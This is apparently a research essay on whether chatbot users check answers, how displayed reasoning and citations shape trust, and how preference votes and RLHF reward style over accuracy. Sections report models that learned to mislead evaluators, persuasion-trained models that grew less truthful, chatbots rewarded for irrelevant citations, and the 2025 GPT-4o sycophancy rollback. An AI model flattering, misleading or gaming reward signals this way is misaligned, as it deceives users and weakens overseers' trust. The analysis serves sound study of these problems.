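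In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Biswas and Lin used an AI model to label each reply "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if the user disputed or corrected the answer, and "accepting" if the user carried on. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies, with similar rates in ShareChat (30.3%) and WildChat (25.2%).

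Much of this questioning may have taken little effort. Typing "Are you sure?" takes a few seconds, but the reply comes from the same model that may have made the mistake. A programmer can challenge an answer by reporting that the suggested code crashed, without having studied the code. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five qualifying exchanges, the tenth with the most questioning had rates of about 71% or more. That group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. This fits the checking rule, because running a program is an easy way to find out that it doesn't work.

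The true rate of checking could be higher or lower than 28.7%. The logs don't record source clicks or outside browsing, so a user who looked up the answer elsewhere without mentioning it counts as accepting. Users who read the answer and left don't appear at all, and many of them may have accepted it unchecked. One person reviewed a sample of the AI's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but Biswas and Lin don't know how many checking or challenging replies the AI missed.

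They also looked at what the answers gave users to check. In 31.9% of qualifying exchanges, the answer appealed to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority. Only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Software identified the appeals to authority, and a small audit confirmed only about two thirds of those it flagged. After correcting for this, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses. Some links that users saw on screen may be missing from the released records, so 1.33% probably understates how often a source was available. Still, an answer that mentions an official report without linking to it sounds well supported but is almost as hard to check as one that mentions no source.

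Users questioned answers more often when they included a web address. After adjustment for platform, subject and answer length, users were about 1.7 times as likely to check such an answer rather than accept it, and about 1.9 times as likely to challenge it rather than accept it. The links may have helped people find problems, or chatbots may have given links mostly on disputed subjects and to users who already had doubts. Visible reasoning had no consistent association with whether users checked or challenged an answer. When reasoning was visible, challenges made up a larger share of the questioning in ShareChat and a smaller share in WildChat.

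### How often people open the sources

Click data can fill part of the gap in the conversation logs. Google now places an AI-written summary with links to its sources, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* describes a 2025 study in which the research organisation Pew followed 68,879 searches, about 18% of which produced an overview. When an overview appeared, people clicked on one of its sources 1% of the time and on an ordinary search result 8% of the time. Without an overview, they clicked on an ordinary result 15% of the time. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same rates for ordinary results and finds that the difference remains after controlling for the type of query. It counts a click on a source only if the next page a person visited matched one of the overview's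 first three links, so it would miss clicks on later links.

Chatbot users open sources more often, but still infrequently. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates. Participants hovered over its references, which brings up a short preview, about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. They were still highly satisfied with most of the systems, including Qwen, a Chinese model whose references were less accurate. A company going by satisfaction scores would have had little reason to fix those references.

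Surveys produce much higher figures. Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior* reports surveys by the research firm GWI in which 50% of people who use AI search every day said they click through to a cited source, compared with 28% of those who use it weekly or a few times a month and 14% of those who use it less. These figures don't necessarily contradict Pew's 1%. Someone who searches once a day and opens one source a month can truthfully say they click on sources, even though they do so in only about 3% of searches. People may also remember being more careful than they were.

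Leaving a source unopened is often sensible, because many searches are about things like a film's release date, where a mistake does almost no harm. It becomes a problem when users treat the mere presence of a source as evidence that the answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that the models that cited sources most often were not the most accurate. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

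### Displayed reasoning raises trust more than performance

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use an AI chatbot's reasoning when they can see it. In the experiment, 559 people in the United States were given ten logic problems modelled on the American law school entrance test. Everyone had to consult the chatbot at least once per problem, and the chatbot alone would have got five of the ten right. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and a third read the full raw reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer.

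| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The summary made people trust the chatbot more and enjoy using it more, but it didn't help them solve problems. The difference in trust was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations. People who saw the summary also spent longer on the study, an average of 59 minutes against 43, although some of that time went on extra questions about the reasoning. Participants in every group greatly overestimated their scores, even though they expected a bonus for estimating them correctly.

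Those who read the full reasoning solved 0.72 fewer problems than those who saw only the answer, a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation. But the length of the text may not be the cause. The other two groups used GPT-5, but OpenAI doesn't release its raw reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally well, but the models may have made different kinds of mistakes or written in different styles. The button was another difference. The comparison between the summary and the bare answer has neither problem, so the finding that summaries raise trust without raising performance is more secure.

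A chatbot user often has information that the model lacks, and visible reasoning could help by showing what the model left out. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people who played hiring managers and earned money for each correct decision. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI both had each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also learned how well the candidate's personality suited the job, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have this information. In every round, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds.

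When participants saw no reasoning, their final decisions in the second part matched the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time. Brief reasoning raised this to 81.3% and longer reasoning to 81.7%. The extra information about personality improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when participants saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with longer reasoning. Some of that difference may come from higher starting accuracy, because seeing the reasoning had slightly improved decisions in the first part, where the AI had all the information the participants had.

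The effects are small, and all three groups made good use of what they knew. But the task was almost ideal for checking, because participants knew before they read the AI's reasoning that the AI couldn't have taken personality into account. The reasoning still made them more likely to agree with the AI.

Text presented as a chatbot's thinking can raise trust even if it contains no reasoning about the problem. In an experiment reported in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for advice about a bad habit and about a difficult feeling. For some, a panel labelled as the chatbot's thinking appeared for five seconds before the advice. It contained a statement of good intentions, such as a promise to rely on expert knowledge or to be kind and not judge the user. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for everyone.

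The statement about expertise raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. The kind statement raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6 and warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. One participant felt reassured that the advice came from reliable sources, though the chatbot had only said it would use them. Neither statement significantly changed how competent people thought the chatbot was or whether they wanted to use it again. The result on reuse matters most for sales, and it suggests that extra trust doesn't automatically bring customers back. But the study lasted about ten minutes and may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

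### Which mistakes readers miss

Readers can use reasoning to check an answer only if they notice when the reasoning is wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to judge one piece of AI reasoning each. Each piece was about a picture and a short description of a situation, and ended with a verdict on whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put one kind of mistake into the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

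| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust fell when readers were likely to notice the mistake but otherwise held up fairly well. Most readers didn't notice missing steps, which Park and colleagues also found to be the most common mistake in the reasoning that AI models produce on their own. The congratulatory answer to the tax question has the same kind of mistake. It leaves out the limit of 30 square metres, so readers can't compare that limit with the rest of the answer.

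If a check finds only a share d of the mistakes, it is worth its cost when p × L × d is greater than c. For the phone plan with a 5% chance of error, a reader who catches 39% of mistakes saves $0.39 on average, less than the $0.50 the check costs. A reader who catches 69% saves $0.69. So shorter or clearer reasoning doesn't make checking worthwhile if the typical mistake is something the text leaves out.

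Confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" also made readers less likely to report an error, with odds about 39% lower than for neutral wording, but had almost no effect on agreement or trust. A company that tracked only trust ratings would therefore miss that a more confident style was making its customers less careful.

Agreement and trust were strongly correlated, at 0.82. Park and colleagues conclude that people often trust a system because they agree with its verdict. But trust could also affect agreement, since people who spot a mistake have good reason to reject the verdict. Because everyone saw some reasoning, the experiment can't show whether readers would have trusted a verdict alone more or less. Moral questions are also an unusually hard test, because nobody can look up the right answer.

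### When visible reasoning helps

Some experiments do find a benefit. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 high school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered difficult questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgment. The researchers split them into five groups of 25, each with a different kind of explanation. These included raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and summaries and arguments written by other models.

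| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw raw reasoning accepted many more right answers but about the same number of wrong ones, so they told the two apart as well as people who read the two-sided arguments. These figures support only part of the paper's conclusion that raw reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If raw reasoning had simply made every answer more convincing, people would have accepted more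 wrong answers too.

But someone who checks an answer mostly wants to catch mistakes. The raw reasoning didn't help with that, while the two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about seven percentage points. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments by 25 people, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The benefit also seems to depend on the reader. Participants who might have solved a problem given more time judged 47.4% of answers correctly with only the answer, 61.7% with the raw reasoning and 64.0% with arguments on both sides. Those who already knew how to solve the problem did best with no explanation, at 80.0%. *Graphionale* (2026) found a similar difference between readers when it compared reasoning drawn as a graph with the same kind of reasoning in ordinary text. On verbal problems, the graphs helped mainly people who enjoy thinking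 hard, but on visual problems they made trust less accurate for these people and others alike.

Readers check reasoning best when it is short and they know they are looking for a mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people recruited in university classes the same problem worked out in six formats. The solutions averaged about four steps, and some contained one false step. When the model had reasoned step by step, participants found the false step 95.5% of the time and reported a mistake in 7.7% of the sound solutions. When it had written a plan first and then carried it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

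These figures probably overstate how much visible reasoning helps, because participants could compare the six versions of the same problem, which makes a wrong number much easier to spot than in a single chatbot answer. Each format also received at most 50 judgments, divided between sound and flawed solutions. Even so, the large difference between two fairly similar formats suggests that the layout of the reasoning matters, and that adding headings and plans can make checking harder.

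Sources can also help. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues on general knowledge questions, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation was inconsistent. A source gives readers something independent to compare the answer with, whereas an explanation comes from the same model and may repeat its mistake.

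This helps explain why the results differ so much. Lim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues asked people to judge a solution, so checking was the whole task. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to solve problems, and many used the reasoning to get an answer. Payment doesn't explain the difference, because the hiring managers also earned money for being right. Readers did better when they had something to compare with the model's reasoning, such as an opposing argument, a source or another solution. Most chatbot users are trying to get something done, and they see one explanation, from the model that gave the answer.

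### Are people who like visible reasoning using it to check?

After each question, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Only half of all the answers in the study were right. When participants said the raw reasoning had helped, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This isn't a controlled comparison, because someone who already believes an answer may find the reasoning behind it more helpful. Participants could also have called the reasoning helpful when it exposed a mistake, but that seems to have been rare.

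Participants rated the one-sided argument for the answer helpful most often, at 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the raw reasoning. A different model had written that argument afterwards, so it could not have shown how the AI reached the answer. The argument also led participants to accept the largest number of wrong answers.

Fernandes and colleagues asked people to describe how they had used the chatbot. Among those who saw a summary of its reasoning, 28.6% had worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's, while 27.5% had mostly taken the chatbot's answers. Among those who saw the full reasoning, the figures were 20.8% and 35.3%. Most of the others had let the reasoning guide them through the problem. That can be useful, but someone who follows the chatbot's steps is likely to repeat its mistakes.

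People's reports of how careful they are may be unreliable. Participants who rated themselves highly at planning, monitoring and evaluating their thinking when they worked with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than the others did. A company that surveyed its users about whether they check answers could easily be misled.

The study by Lim and colleagues is more encouraging, because people didn't dislike the format that was easiest to check. They emphasise that the most popular format, in which the model plans first, was one of the worst for finding mistakes. But it beat plain step-by-step reasoning by only 13 votes to 11, and step-by-step reasoning was the best for finding mistakes and got the highest ratings for clarity and for how far people would rely on it.

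Most people who like visible reasoning don't seem to use it to check answers. They find the chatbot more trustworthy or pleasant, and a company can produce those feelings with text that is useless for checking. Fernandes and colleagues found that a short summary produced as much trust and enjoyment as the full reasoning, and Cox and colleagues raised trust with a statement of good intentions. Companies that display reasoning to please such users have little incentive to make it easy to check.

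Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of users compare a model's reasoning with their own. If they are the only users who can recognise the more reliable model, they fall well short of the 50% share at which an upgrade became profitable in the earlier two-company example. They could still have disproportionate influence if they are the customers with the most to lose from a mistake, because those customers benefit most from easier checking.

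## What do preference votes reward, and what does training on them produce?

Most people who like visible reasoning don't seem to use it to check answers, so the votes that AI companies collect for training could easily reward something other than reasoning users can check.

### From votes to a reward model

A reward model scores each answer and predicts votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. Conversely, if A wins a share p of the votes, its lead is ln(p / (1 − p)). The penalty for each vote is −ln P, where P is the chance the reward model gave that the winning answer would win, and developers train the model to minimize the total penalty.

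In preference votes, people who don't check answers can outvote a minority who do. Suppose a quarter of voters check and always reject a wrong answer, while 70% of the rest prefer it because it is friendlier. The wrong answer wins 52.5% of the votes, so it gets the higher score. More than 28.6% of voters would have to check to reverse the result.

When the company trains the chatbot on these scores, a habit can grow only if the chatbot already shows it sometimes. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the push towards a habit is proportional to

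q × (1 − q) × b,

where q is the share of answers that show the habit and b is what the habit adds to the score.

Suppose 55% of voters prefer a tax answer with a compliment to the same answer without one, and 60% prefer an answer that quotes the correct rule to one that doesn't. The compliment adds 0.20 to the score and the quotation adds 0.41. If the chatbot compliments users in half of its answers but quotes the correct rule in only 5%, training's initial push is 0.050 toward the compliment and 0.019 toward the quotation. The compliment therefore spreads more than twice as fast at first, even though voters prefer the quotation. With enough training the quotation could catch up, but developers usually stop early or keep the chatbot close to its starting point, because reward models become unreliable for unusual answers. As a result, training tends to raise the score through things the chatbot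 already does readily.

### Style in public rankings

Public rankings of AI models use the same formula, with one score for each model instead of each answer. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked how much of a model's score came from style. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, published their method in August 2024. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the formula, so that style gets its own coefficients and no longer counts towards the model's score. For length, the difference is

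(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Models read and write word fragments called tokens. On this measure, a 520-token answer is only 0.02 units longer than a 500-token answer, while a 40-token answer is 0.33 units longer than a 20-token answer. Li and colleagues also counted headings, lists and bold text, but length mattered most. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

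Even with the correction, the ranking doesn't measure legibility. A tax answer that quotes the rule and shows the calculation is longer than a bare figure, and the method treats the extra words as if they were padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. They planned randomised trials to separate the two effects.

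The corrections have since spread. In 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, and Arena announced that it would apply the extended method to every category of its ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another public ranking that measures and controls for style. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *SciArena*, a ranking for questions about scientific literature that covered 47 models by January 2026. They tell the models to write plain text, and another model makes the formatting consistent before anyone votes. They also remove the raw reasoning, so votes can reward only the final answer.

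None of these corrections tests whether an answer is right. They also change how votes count in the ranking but leave the votes themselves unchanged, so a company that trains a reward model on the original votes will still reward length and formatting unless it corrects for them itself.

### What citations earn from the public

Sources should help a reader check an answer more than any other part of it. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web, using a public site with users in 136 countries. People preferred answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209), but longer answers had a larger advantage (0.334).

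To test whether citation quality affected votes, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations, downloaded the cited pages and had an AI model compare each page with the claim it was meant to support. Voters favored responses with supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) about as much as those with irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes.

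In the Bradley–Terry formula, a coefficient of 0.29 corresponds to a win rate of 57.2% against an otherwise equal answer, and 0.27 to 56.7%. These win rates are for a one-unit gap in normalised citation counts, not for one extra citation. If Miroyan and colleagues scaled citations as Li and colleagues scaled length, a one-unit gap would mean that one answer has supporting citations and the other has none. An answer with six supporting citations would be only 0.2 units ahead of an answer with four, and would win 51.4% of the time.

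The two coefficients are nearly equal on any scale, so training can teach a chatbot to cite sources without checking that they support its claims. Suppose a chatbot can either search for a supporting source, and cite nothing if the search fails, or attach any source on the same subject. The second method always earns 0.27. The first earns 0.29 when it succeeds, so it has to succeed more than 93% of the time to earn more on average. Searches probably succeed less often than that on difficult questions, where users most need a good source.

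The evidence for this near-equality is only a correlation in a small sample, and answers with many citations may also be more thorough in ways that voters noticed. Some of the "irrelevant" citations pointed to a page on a closely related topic, or to one that said slightly less than the answer claimed, and a reader could reasonably find those useful.

Votes also reward substance to some extent. Miroyan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the general site, hiding citations from voters. Overall, the two versions did about equally well, with 143 votes for the one with search, 156 for the other and 245 ties. But voters significantly preferred the version with search when they wanted to look up a fact. For requests for practical guidance, such as help with faulty code, the number of citations made no significant difference to votes, perhaps because people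 can try the advice themselves.

### Why researchers vote differently

SciArena is a useful comparison because its voters were researchers. The first 102 had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Zhao and colleagues also used an AI model to judge the citations, but they counted irrelevant citations together with contradicting ones.

| Effect on votes (coefficient) | Search Arena, general public | SciArena, researchers |
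|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Included above |
| Longer answers | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers rewarded good citations and punished bad ones about equally. A chatbot trained on their votes would not be rewarded for citing a source that doesn't support its claim.

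Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked more closely at 12,249 SciArena comparisons with a clear winner. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. The measure is

−Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers twice each scores 2. One that cites a single paper five times and three others once each also has eight citations, but scores only 1.55.

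An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, an effect barely distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 3.5 points). An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

Because the analysis holds diversity constant, the negative effect of citation count mostly reflects extra citations that add little variety, such as several references to a paper the answer has already cited. It doesn't mean that researchers dislike evidence. Citing a new source increases both citation count and diversity. Zhao and colleagues didn't separate the two, which explains how they could find a slightly positive effect of citation count in votes from the same platform.

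Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a second collection of scientific questions, whose judges held or were studying for doctorates. Diversity again helped (11.7 points) and a higher count again hurt (6.5 points). The judges also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points. A reader can spot this mistake without opening a source, so the penalty is little evidence that the judges checked the claims. They also preferred longer answers, by 21.4 points, so style can still influence experts.

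Access to sources probably doesn't explain the difference between researchers and the public. The researchers could open the cited papers, and Search Arena's users could presumably open the web pages linked in their answers. Nobody recorded whether the researchers opened the papers, and in other studies, people shown links seldom clicked them.

Expertise is a better explanation because it makes checking easier. A specialist may recognise an unsuitable paper from its authors and date, while someone new to the subject would have to open the page and understand it. The task may also matter, since a researcher who asks for literature wants the papers, while someone choosing a laptop mostly wants a recommendation. SciArena also gave both models the same 30 passages and removed most differences in formatting, so voters had less to judge besides the content and the citations.

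The studies can't separate these explanations, because no group of ordinary users judged the SciArena answers. Expertise and purpose together seem the most likely cause. If so, companies could get better training data by paying specialists to vote on questions in their own fields, though this would cost far more than collecting votes from the public.

### When AI models cast the votes

Because expert votes are slow and expensive to collect, developers often ask an AI model to choose between answers instead. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four such judges. On the SciArena questions, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers who had voted. Three also favoured longer answers, by 9 to 11 points per standard deviation of length, while the researchers had no clear preference on length. On ResearchQA, the AI judges didn't share the human judges' clear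 dislike of mismatched references.

The AI judges saw the citations but couldn't open the sources. Hou and colleagues damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair to test which faults affected the judges' choices. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles pointed to the wrong pages, lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the difference was significant for just two of the four judges. For a user who wants to check a claim, a link to the wrong page is a much worse fault than a wrong year, but training a chatbot on these judgments would reward fixing the year more than fixing the link.

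AI judges also disagree with experts fairly often. Zhao and colleagues found that the best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, picked the researchers' favourite 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves. Replacing human voters with AI therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the AI can open the sources and check them.

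### Did preference training teach models to mislead?

The best-known experiment on the effects of such training is now largely of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard name for training on human preferences. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

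| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training made people approve of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The programs also became harder to read. Faulty programs had more complicated logic and were less often divided into small named parts, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem was easier to follow and passed 58.3%.

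The programming result is the most striking, but it didn't come from votes. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This was a reasonable substitute, since its correlation with human evaluators' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between the evaluators themselves. Even so, only the first row of the table describes a model trained on public votes.

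Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found a serious problem with the story task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut the stories off after fewer than 500 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. The reward models saw none of the story. In 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from the truncated text, so it could raise its score only by making its answer sound right.

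Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward model based on public votes, and gave the full stories to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. When they kept those changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the corrected model would still have made wrong answers more convincing.

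*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that a reward model without the story is realistic because real evaluators don't have time to read long documents either. That fairly describes a voter who never opens a source, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer. Readers of the original paper also couldn't have known about either restriction.

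The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. Still, the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, and they didn't rerun the experiment. They also accept the general risk, which has appeared in products trained on users' reactions, such as GPT-4o.

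The corrected experiment gives some reason for optimism about legibility, because public votes trained the model to be accurate once the reward model was given the evidence. If an answer contains the passage it relies on, a reward model can compare the claim with that passage, even if the voters who supplied its training data rarely looked at the evidence.

### Models trained to win an audience

Sellers and politicians can also train models directly on what persuades people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages and explained why. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of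 the audience preferred. The results below come from a second method, which also trained each model to predict the audience's explanations.

Another OpenAI model compared each message with the original product description, biography or article, and flagged false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate against the untrained model, in points | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training |
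|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became less truthful in five of the six cases, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

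El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make the results sound more dramatic. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, the share of misleading pitches rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%.

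False claims can't explain most of the success either. After training, the share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if all the additional misleading pitches had turned certain losses into wins, they would account for only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's social media posts, false claims could explain at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain. Unless the detector missed many false claims, the gains came mainly from changes in style or emphasis, though the models also became somewhat less accurate.

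Simulated audiences may not react as people do, and El and Zou checked this only for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. However, they only said which pitch made them more likely to buy and didn't spend any money.

The simulated audience also saw only the two messages, so it couldn't check their claims. A real shopper can read the product page, or return the watch case when it turns out not to be silicone. The customer for a model that writes sales pitches is the seller, who may be satisfied with a model that misleads shoppers.

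## Do flattery and persuasion pay?

An AI company can profit from flattery if flattered users rate its chatbot highly and keep coming back. It can profit from persuasion if someone else, such as an advertiser, pays to influence those users. But a flattering answer can still be easy to check. A chatbot can congratulate a taxpayer on a fine workroom and then quote the right rule and show the calculation, while a cold, critical answer can be impossible to check. Evidence that flattery is profitable shows that users reward something besides accuracy. It bears on legibility only where the chatbot agrees with users instead of giving them facts or arguments they could have checked.

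### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

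The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This account supports the view that product metrics select for sycophancy. Users' ratings helped shape the model, and its developer then released it despite testers' doubts because users in the A/B test liked it.

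The episode gives weaker support to the view that customers punished sycophancy. OpenAI reversed course within days and lists early usage and user feedback among its reasons, but it doesn't report cancelled subscriptions or a fall in use. It may have acted to protect its reputation, or because its own published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy.

The two views are compatible. An A/B test averages users' reactions, so mild approval from most users can hide strong objections from a few. After a full release, those few can publish the worst examples.

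Users didn't have to look anything up to see that the chatbot was gushing. They probably wouldn't have protested about an incorrect tax figure given in a neutral tone, so the quick reversal is little reason to expect the same correction for errors that users can't see.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as invented facts, deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. That makes its releases less dependent on user approval, though it relies on the company's judgement.

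GPT-4o also had devoted users. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The users who protested were attached to the version that remained after the April rollback, and many missed its warmth, so their protests don't show that they wanted the extreme flattery back. The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's appeal, because most people on the free plan couldn't choose it.

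### What companies learn from whether users return

Ratings record how a user felt about one answer. Companies also track engagement, which includes how often and how long people use a product, and retention, the share still using it after a given time. Retention affects revenue more directly, and small increases in it are valuable. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber stays for 1 / (1 − 0.90) = 10 months. At 91%, the average is 11.1 months, so one extra percentage point raises income per subscriber by 11%.

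Detecting that one-point difference reliably takes about 13,500 users in each group of an A/B test. A company with a billion users can easily run such a test, but most academic experiments are far too small. Companies therefore have the best evidence on whether checkable answers keep customers, and outside researchers mostly have to ask people whether they would come back.

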